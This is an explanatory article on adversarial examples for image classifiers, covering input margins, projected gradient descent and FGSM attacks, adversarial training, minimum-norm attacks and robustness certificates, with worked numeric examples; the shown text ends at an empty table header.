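# Small classifier margins and projected gradient descent attacks: why tiny perturbations fool accurate models

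## Classifiers, decision boundaries and margins

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right class for a large set of labelled pictures, and researchers then measure its accuracy on other pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed too slightly to alter its true class, but enough that the classifier gets it wrong. More than a decade of work has not removed the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on a network of a standard design that classifies 94.78% of test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may shift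 every colour value by about 3% of its range.

### Scores, loss and gradients

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a picture x is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. This list can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class, written f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and outputs the class with the highest score.

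The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes and two classes tie for the highest score. It is a curve in two dimensions and a surface, possibly a very crumpled one, in 3,072 dimensions.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the scores are, and this number is the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write in a form that makes its effect easy to see. For an input x whose true class is y,

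loss = log( 1 + Σ exp( f_k(x) − f_y(x) ) ),

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes k. Only differences between scores matter. With two classes and tied scores, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the correct class leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it leads by 4, the loss is 0.02. It keeps falling as the lead grows and never reaches zero, so training goes on widening the lead even after the network has every training picture right.

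An attacker can use the same loss. Its gradient is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one adjustable number rises. Training uses the slopes for the weights with the pictures held fixed, while the attacker holds the weights fixed and computes a slope for each of the picture's 3,072 colour values. These slopes show which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss. With two classes, the loss depends on the picture only through the correct class's lead, so raising the loss is the same as shrinking that lead. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) study in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed region after each step.

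### The size of a perturbation

Defining "allowed region" and "slightly" requires a way to measure the size of a perturbation δ, which is the list of changes to the input values. Most papers use one of two measures. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4.

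The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The inputs within distance ε of x form the ball around x. This ball is round in L2 but a cube in L-infinity, because each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Mądry and colleagues chose the cube as a convenient stand-in for the set of images that look the same as x to a person, and they note that better notions of perceptual similarity still need research.

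For CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight steps. The longest perturbation within this budget moves all 3,072 values by the full amount and has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. By comparison, Salvatore and colleagues note that two random points in this space have an expected squared distance of 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6. (Random points look like static, so this is only a rough yardstick for photographs.) The norm matters as well as the size of the budget. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let an attacker turn one black pixel white, since that changes three scaled values from 0 to 1 and has length √3, about 1.73.

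### The input margin and the score gap

The input margin of x is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, in a stated norm. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The score gap is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.

Many papers use "margin" for both the distance from an input to the decision boundary and the gap between class scores, which causes confusion. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines them separately as "input margin" and "class margin", and Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the two are very different despite their similar names. From here on, "margin" always means the input margin. Multiplying all of a network's scores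 by ten shows the difference. Every score gap grows tenfold and the loss on correctly classified pictures drops, but the scores still tie at the same inputs, so the boundary and the margins stay the same.

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on the gap between the class scores and how quickly that gap can shrink as the input moves. This relationship is exact for a classifier with a linear score. With two classes, such a classifier can use a single score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The attacker looks for the smallest δ that brings the score to zero and so reaches the boundary.

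In L2 the most efficient direction is straight along w, and each unit of length changes the score by the L2 norm of w. In L-infinity the attacker may move every value by the same amount at no extra cost, so the best plan is to move all of them, each in the direction that its weight's sign dictates. Each unit of budget then changes the score by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w. This maximum change per unit of perturbation is the dual norm of the weights, and the margin is

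margin = |score| / (dual norm of w).

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a closed-form formula for the smallest perturbation itself under both norms. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and an input's score is 2.

- In L2, the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 2/5 = 0.4. The perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), and it lowers the score by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2.
- In L-infinity, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the margin is 2/7, or about 0.286. The perturbation lowers both values by 2/7, and the score again falls by 2.

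Each perturbation is the best in its own norm and slightly wasteful in the other. The L2 solution moves one value by 0.32, which is more than 0.286, and the L-infinity solution has a Euclidean length of 0.404. (Both end exactly on the boundary, where the score is zero, and an attacker has to go a hair further to change the answer.)

A neural network's scores are not linear, but close to a given input they are nearly so, and the same division gives an estimate. Elsayed and colleagues replace the weights by the gradient of the score difference with respect to the input:

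margin ≈ score gap / (dual norm of the gradient of the gap).

With more than two classes, one has to estimate the distance to the boundary for every wrong class, by dividing the predicted class's lead by the rate at which that lead can shrink, and keep the smallest result. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. If it trails by 2 and the lead can shrink at a rate of 5, its boundary is about 0.4 away, while a third class that trails by 3 with a rate of 10 has a boundary about 0.3 away.

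The estimate can mislead when the slope changes away from x. Hein and Andriushchenko turn it into a guarantee by replacing the slope at x with the steepest rate at which the gap can fall anywhere within a chosen radius R of x. The answer then cannot change within a distance of gap/rate, or within R if that is smaller. If the gap is 2, the slope at x is 5, and the steepest slope within a radius of 0.3 is 10, the estimate is 0.4 but the guaranteed distance is 0.2. For linear classifiers, their bound equals the true margin. A proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the answer for a given input is called a certificate.

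An input's exact margin generally can't be computed for a deep network, because finding the nearest boundary point is too hard. Researchers instead bound it from below with a certificate, which proves that no crossing exists within some distance, and from above with a successful attack, which finds a crossing. The score gap takes only a single run of the network, so Ngnawé and colleagues examined whether it could substitute for the margin, at least for ranking inputs from fragile to safe. In most of the networks they examined, all trained to resist attacks, inputs with larger gaps tended to have larger margins, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Two networks were exceptions, and the definitions of gap and margin don't guarantee that the two rankings agree.

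The formula also shows that a margin can be small because the gap is small or because the gap can shrink quickly as the input moves. Cross-entropy loss rewards a large gap but has no term for how quickly it shrinks, so Hein and Andriushchenko add one to the training objective. Without such a term, a network can classify an input correctly with a large gap even though a very small change to the input would make it wrong.

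### Small margins and vulnerability

A correctly classified input has an adversarial example within the budget exactly when its margin is smaller than the budget, provided that the true class does not change inside the ball. This follows from the definitions. If the nearest boundary is closer than ε, some perturbation within the budget crosses it, and if it is further away, none does. (When the two are equal, the outcome turns on how the classifier breaks ties.)

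The proviso that the true class stays the same matters because, if a perturbation really turned a panda into a wombat, a classifier would be right to change its answer. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build this proviso into their definition by comparing the trained classifier with a "ground-truth" classifier, which represents how a person would label the picture. The ground truth also has a decision boundary, and every input has a margin to it. For linear classifiers, Petersen and Zech prove that an adversarial example exists whenever the input's margin to the true boundary is larger than its margin to the learned one. A margin is therefore too small only relative to the distance at which the correct answer changes. For photographs, it is rarely in doubt that the correct label survives a perturbation of up to 8/255, but it can be at much larger budgets.

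Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget ε. These are the inputs that it classifies correctly and that lie further than ε from the decision boundary. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where it failed. An estimate of 0% is exact, however, because the attack has found an error within the budget for every test input. The network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy therefore has a decision boundary within 8/255 of every test photograph that it classifies correctly.

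Having small margins is the geometric description of an accurate classifier's vulnerability to small perturbations, so it cannot also explain that vulnerability. Why training produces small margins remains an open question.

### The discovery

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. They object to the common practice of dating the field from the first results on deep networks.

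Attacks began using gradients in 2013 with *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) later posted online. Their attack follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score for "malicious" step by step. If a step takes the input beyond the allowed distance, the attack moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The attack made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. The paper also tested it on detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to fool a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but this was because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, which left the attack with no slope to follow. Because an attack can stall in this way, its failure is weak evidence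 that a classifier has a wide margin.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for images and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would move an image into a class of their choosing while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.54% of test digits. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors on those digits, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them.

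Szegedy and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the network's accuracy on new pictures, which seemed to show that it had learned the classes. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line, but conceded that they did not understand this deeply. High test accuracy is compatible with such errors because it is measured on pictures drawn from the data, and a test set contains almost nothing from the tiny ball around each picture. The random noise result is also consistent with this, since it means that most directions away from a picture are harmless at that distance. But the suggestion leaves the cause of the errors unexplained. According to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, other early attempts at an explanation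 focused on the nonlinearity of neural networks and on overfitting, the fitting of accidents in the training set. Any explanation has to account for why the boundary passes close to nearly every picture, including those that people classify without hesitation, in networks that make few mistakes on ordinary pictures.

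## How projected gradient descent finds a crossing

Much of the evidence that decision boundaries lie close to ordinary images comes from attacks, and PGD is among the most widely used. It requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients.

### From errors to loss

The attacker wants a perturbation inside the ball that makes the classifier err. Searching for errors directly is hard because the predicted class stays the same until the input crosses a boundary, so a failed attempt gives no hint about where to try next. The loss does give a hint, since it changes with every small movement of the input. PGD therefore works on a substitute problem:

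maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ of size at most ε,

where L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the true class.

Each step relies on a linear approximation of the loss. If g is the gradient at the current point, a short move d changes the loss by about g·d, the sum of each input value's slope times its change. The best move of size α follows the same rule as for a linear classifier, with g in place of the weights.

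- In L-infinity, every value changes by the full α in the direction of its slope's sign, so d = α·sign(g).
- In L2, the move points straight along g, which makes the cosine of the angle between g and d as large as possible, so d = α·g/‖g‖₂.

For g = (0.4, −0.1) and α = 0.25, the L-infinity step is (0.25, −0.25) and the L2 step is about (0.24, −0.06).

The length of g has no effect on the size of either step. This helps the attacker because cross-entropy loss is almost flat where the correct class has a large lead. With two classes and a lead of 10, the loss changes only about 0.00005 times as fast as the lead does, but the attack still takes full-sized steps. It stalls if the computer rounds the slopes to exactly zero. This is one form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make an attack fail even though a boundary is near.

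The simplest attack of this kind spends the whole budget on one L-infinity step from the original picture:

x + ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It needs only one gradient computation, and for a linear classifier it finds the exact worst perturbation. They tried it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images.

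### An example with two inputs

One large step can fail where several small ones succeed. Suppose that a classifier has two inputs, a and b, and that the correct class leads by

s = 0.5 − 0.4a + 0.1b − 0.8ab,

so the classifier errs when s is negative. The input starts at (0, 0), where s = 0.5. The budget is 1 in L-infinity, so a and b can each range from −1 to 1. With two classes, raising the loss means lowering s, and the slopes of s are −0.4 − 0.8b in a and 0.1 − 0.8a in b.

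At the start these slopes are −0.4 and 0.1, so FGSM raises a and lowers b by the full budget, landing on (1, −1). If s were linear, this step would reduce it to exactly zero. But the product term adds 0.8, so s ends at 0.8, further from an error than when it started.

PGD with a step size of 0.25 sets off in the same direction but recomputes the slopes after every step.

| Step | (a, b) | s | Slope in a | Slope in b |
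| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.425 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.075 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | −0.25 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 5 | (1, 0.75) | −0.425 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 6 | (1, 1) | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

After one step, the slope in b has changed sign, so b stops falling and starts to rise. The classifier misclassifies the input at step 4. The fifth step would lead to (1.25, 0.75), which is outside the budget, so PGD moves a back to 1 and leaves b at 0.75. One more step reaches the corner (1, 1), where s is lowest in the square.

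### Projection and clipping

Resetting a to 1 is the "projection" in the attack's name. In general, projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. In L-infinity, this means capping the change to each value at ε. In L2, PGD multiplies any perturbation δ longer than ε by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε and keeps its direction.

The result also has to be a valid picture. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a colour value of 250 with a budget of 8 can move only between 242 and 255. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) combines the two limits in one formula for each value:

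new value = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, proposed value)).

With an L2 budget, the attacker can shrink the perturbation to fit, then clip the pixel values to the valid range. Clipping only moves values back towards the original image, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

For L-infinity, a complete PGD step is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where Π stands for the projection and ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be a better name. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative of the loss.) The idea was not new in 2017. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had introduced a "basic iterative method" that repeats FGSM in small steps, each changing every pixel by 1 on the scale to 255, and clips the result after every step. That method begins at the original picture,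 whereas Mądry and colleagues begin at a random point in the ball.

### Starting points, steps and targets

The two-input example also shows why the starting point matters. The loss has a second peak at the corner (−1, −1), where s is 0 and the classes tie. From (−0.5, −0.75), steps of 0.25 lead to (−0.75, −1) and then to that corner, where both slopes point out of the square and the attack gets stuck without causing a misclassification. With very small steps, about a third of starting points in the square lead there. If an attacker ran PGD from five random points, all five runs would fail only about 0.4% of the time.

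A random start can weaken an attack that takes only one step, because it may use up part of the budget in a useless direction. Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with a version that first adds a small random perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 network trained only on unperturbed pictures, the random version lowered accuracy to 25.1%, against 32.7% for plain FGSM. On a network they had trained to resist PGD, the random version was weaker, leaving accuracy at 60.3%, against 56.1% for plain FGSM.

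The steps must be small enough to follow the gradient as it changes, and there must be enough of them to cross the ball. In tests with different budgets ε, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of size 2.5·ε/100, for a total distance of 2.5ε. The ball is 2ε wide, so the attack can reach the edge from any starting point and still have some distance left to move along it.

The attack needs far fewer steps on many networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255. The attack took a median of three steps to cause an error. It started from the original picture, so the typical crossing was at most 3/255 away.

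More steps do not always make the attack stronger. With a fixed step size and no randomness, each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path forever. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often ends up in such a cycle on the edge of the ball, sometimes alternating between two points. By stopping as soon as a cycle appeared, they cut the number of steps by more than 90% for several networks and got exactly the same robust accuracy. Attackers can use the saved time for new random starts.

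PGD can also aim at a particular wrong class t. The attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct answer and steps downhill, using x − α·sign(∇_x L(θ, x, t)). A fixed target can keep the search from switching between several wrong classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used a refined version of PGD to compare untargeted attacks with attacks aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. In 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10 and two other collections of photographs, the targeted attacks found more errors than untargeted attacks with five restarts.

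### Why the search seemed reliable

A network's loss has many separate peaks as the input varies, and no general theorem guarantees that PGD will find the highest. Climbing uphill would lead to the highest point if the loss were concave in the input, like a single smooth hill. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding the highest peak was intractable and settled for the linear approximation behind FGSM.

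Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks by starting PGD at 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images and running it until the loss stopped rising. They tested both networks with standard training and networks trained to resist PGD. For each image and network, the final loss values fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers.

The runs had found different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be on average, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two peaks but remained much higher than at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

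These networks therefore had many peaks of similar height, unlike the two-input example, where one peak produces an error and the other does not. If the peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one PGD reaches. Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that training works because the many low points of the loss, as a function of the weights, are about equally good.

The experiment shows that restarting PGD rarely helps much, but it can't show that the common value is the true maximum. All 100,000 runs follow gradients, so a feature of the network that hides a higher peak from one run may hide it from all of them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. They conjectured only that no attack using gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. PGD would then be a universal first-order attacker (one that uses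 slopes but not curvature), and a network that withstood it would withstand every other first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

### Training against the attack

The conjecture suggested a defence. If PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation, a network can train on the perturbations that PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

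minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Standard training has only the outer part, with δ fixed at zero.

The min-max objective bears directly on margins. When the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half and so classifies the picture correctly. If the maximum loss in the ball around a picture is below log 2, no perturbation within the budget causes an error, and the margin is larger than ε. This would be a certificate if one could compute the true maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. A low loss under PGD is therefore evidence of a wide margin, not proof.

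In each step of adversarial training, PGD perturbs a batch of training pictures against the network's current weights. The network computes its loss on the perturbed pictures with their original labels, and an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. PGD then perturbs the next batch against the new weights. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for restarts within a batch because each picture comes up many times during training, with a new random start each time.

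Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. But if the loss is smooth and there is a single worst perturbation δ*, then by Danskin's theorem the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. This is because a small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but that shift hardly affects the loss near its peak.

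Real networks do not meet these conditions. Their loss has kinks, and the peaks PGD finds may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues argue that both problems do little harm in practice. They also derived a corollary from the theorem, that when several perturbations tie for worst, training on any one of them will still lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this corollary with a counterexample.

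A training step can raise the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and one perturbation gives a loss of 1 + 2u + v while another gives 1 − 2u + v. At u = v = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1), and a training step of 0.1 times this gradient moves the weights to u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, which is the new worst-case loss. A smaller step would still raise the worst-case loss, but by less. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses. The proof of the corollary shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but at a tie it can also rise in the opposite direction.

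Latorre and colleagues designed a training method that accounts for several perturbations at once, and on CIFAR-10 it improved robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mainly on experiments. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily during training.

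### The results of 2017

The choice of attack during training turned out to matter a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-perturbed digits, which reduced one network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues tested whether protection of this sort holds up against a stronger attack. These are their results for three copies of a large CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255 in L-infinity:

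| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under FGSM | Under PGD (20 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples did better on pictures perturbed by FGSM than on ordinary ones, but PGD fooled it every time. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them, but its decision boundary still lay within 8/255 of every test picture it classified correctly. Only the network trained on PGD examples kept any accuracy under PGD, and this training lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about eight percentage points. The smaller network in the same experiments scored lower under PGD.

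On MNIST the defence worked much better. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and trained with 40 steps of 0.01. This budget is very large for photographs, but digits are nearly black and white, so they remain readable. A budget above 0.5 would make the task meaningless because the attacker could turn every image a uniform grey. The network classified 98.8% of ordinary test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. A network with standard training had 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits but only 6.4% under FGSM.

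Part of the MNIST network's success came from thresholding its input, which suits black-and-white images. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that these had become thresholds, which output zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. A change to a dark pixel then has no effect unless it pushes the pixel over the threshold. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

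In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still count adversarial training among the most effective ways to make networks robust, but they say it still involves a trade-off with accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### What later attacks found

Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited others to attack them, which tested the conjecture. The first white-box result on the leaderboard of their *MNIST challenge* (2017) came from PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, which reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021 the best attack had lowered this to 88.00%. Several of the attacks in between also used gradients but chose better starting points or targets. Croce and Hein ran an ensemble of four attacks on the published networks and obtained 88.50% for MNIST and 44.04% for CIFAR-10, compared with 47.04% for PGD on CIFAR-10. So for these two networks and the L-infinity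 norm, PGD had missed only a few percentage points of error.

The conjecture held up much less well when the norm changed. Mądry and colleagues also tried L2 attacks on the MNIST network they had trained against L-infinity perturbations. PGD found almost no errors even with a budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change the digit a person sees. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was far more fragile. They suspect that the learned thresholds mask the gradients. PGD has overestimated the robustness of networks with other defences by even more.

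### What maximising the loss leaves out

The loss is only a substitute for the error that the attacker wants. With more than two classes, a perturbation that causes an error can have a lower loss than one that doesn't. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, a second class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The loss is about 2.2, but the correct class still has the highest probability. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, which causes an error even though the loss is only about 0.71. An attacker who maximised the loss perfectly would pick the first perturbation and miss the error.

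To avoid this, Robey and colleagues run a separate attack for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score, and keep the best result. If the true maximum is positive, some perturbation within the budget fools the classifier, and if it is negative, none does. Finding that maximum is still no easier than before. The choice of objective made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 46.8% under an attack on the difference between scores and 45.8% under PGD with cross-entropy loss.

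PGD also does not search for the nearest crossing, because it moves to increase the loss, which keeps rising beyond the boundary. In the two-input example, it first finds an error at (1, 0.5) and then continues to the corner (1, 1). Both points use the full budget. The nearest crossing in L-infinity is at (0.625, 0.625), where s is exactly zero, so the margin is 0.625. (Dividing the score gap by the dual norm of its gradient at the start would give 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is too high because the slopes steepen along the way.)

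The size of the perturbation that PGD returns is therefore a poor estimate of the margin. An attacker can get a better estimate by repeating PGD with different budgets. In the example, it succeeds with a budget of 0.7 and fails with 0.6. For a deep network, only the successes are conclusive. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did in their original search. Croce and Hein include one of these attacks in their ensemble, alongside two versions of PGD.

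## How close accurate classifiers are to their boundaries

PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, so it can show that a boundary lies within that budget but not how far away it is. Measuring that distance, the margin, requires a different kind of search. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The scores of such a network are exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions, so a solver could in principle find the nearest boundary point by searching the regions. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in general, and that it takes too much computation for large networks with standard training. Researchers therefore use certificates to bound the margin from below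 and attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation to bound it from above.

### Minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point and jumps to where the boundary would then be. It repeats this until the predicted class changes. With two classes and a score gap s, each step in L2 is

r = −s(x) · ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖₂².

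In the two-input example from the previous section, s is 0.5 at the origin and its slopes are −0.4 and 0.1. The squared length of the gradient is 0.17, so DeepFool's first step is (1.18, −0.29). If s were linear, it would now be zero, but the product term leaves it at 0.28. The slopes at the new point are −0.16 and −0.84, and the second step, (0.06, 0.32), leads to (1.24, 0.02), where s is about −0.02 and the classifier errs. DeepFool also lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, because it often stops exactly on the boundary. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to every wrong class at each step and steps toward the nearest.

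This perturbation has a length of 1.24, but the nearest crossing is at about (0.72, 0.45), 0.85 from the origin. DeepFool missed it because it computes each step from the latest point without accounting for that point's distance from the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest perturbation.

Croce and Hein's FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) attack corrects this. At each step it finds the nearest point on the approximate boundary twice, once from the current point and once from the original picture, and moves to a weighted mix of the two. Whenever it crosses the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, so it gradually moves along the boundary towards the original. An older L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for failing to cause an error, and tries many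 different weights. A 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary inwards.

These attacks can estimate robust accuracy at every perturbation budget from a single run, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. They find a smallest perturbation for each test picture, and the share of pictures whose perturbation exceeds a given budget is the estimate for that budget.

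### Certificates

A certificate has to cover every point in the ball, including those that no attack would visit. One method is to bound each part of the calculation separately. In the two-input example, suppose that a and b may each change by up to t. Then −0.4a is at least −0.4t, 0.1b is at least −0.1t, and −0.8ab is at least −0.8t², so

s ≥ 0.5 − 0.5t − 0.8t².

The right-hand side is positive for every t below about 0.54, so the L-infinity margin is at least that large. PGD succeeded with a budget of 0.7, so the margin is between 0.54 and 0.7, and the true value is 0.625. The certified bound is lower than the true margin because it adds worst cases that can't occur together. The first term is lowest when a = t and the second when b = −t, but the third is lowest only when a and b have the same sign.

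In a deep network this slack can build up from layer to layer until the bound is useless, so some researchers train networks to keep such bounds tight. In 2020 Croce and Hein attacked one of these, an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues. The network provably classifies at least 93.32% of test digits correctly under every L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.3, and the attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 percentage points. The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy were much further apart for photographs at that time, and Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

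### Measured distances

Croce and Hein's 2019 measurements include a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers and standard training, which classified 89.2% of test pictures correctly. The smallest perturbations that the FAB attack found averaged 0.006 in L-infinity, or about 1.5/255, and 0.21 in L2, which is a root-mean-square change of about 1/255 per colour value. DeepFool gave larger averages on the same network, 0.008 and 0.28. The Carlini-Wagner attack also gave 0.21 in L2. It searches quite differently from FAB, so their agreement suggests, but does not prove, that the true L2 mean is not much lower.

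Margins vary from picture to picture, but few are wide. Under the best attack at each budget, the network's accuracy was 55.6% at 1/255, 37.4% at 1.5/255, 21.2% at 2/255 and 5.4% at 3/255. More than half of the pictures it classified correctly without an attack therefore had margins smaller than 1.5/255. Margins on MNIST were about eleven times as wide in L-infinity, with a mean of 0.066.

A more accurate network can still have narrow margins. The WideResNet-28-10 that Salvatore and colleagues report on, a much larger network, has 94.78% accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image, treating both as vectors. In 2015 they found a mean ratio of 0.19% for GoogLeNet, which had 68.7% accuracy.

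In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. They put a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder and trained it to tell apart 15 kinds of vegetable seed. They repeated the task with ResNet-50, a common image network. Their attack followed the gradient in small steps until the prediction changed, and they recorded the distortion needed to fool the classifier on 90% of the pictures it had got right. This is a stricter measure than an average because it leaves out only the most resistant tenth.

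| Network and data | Upper bound on the distance to the boundary |
| --- | --- |
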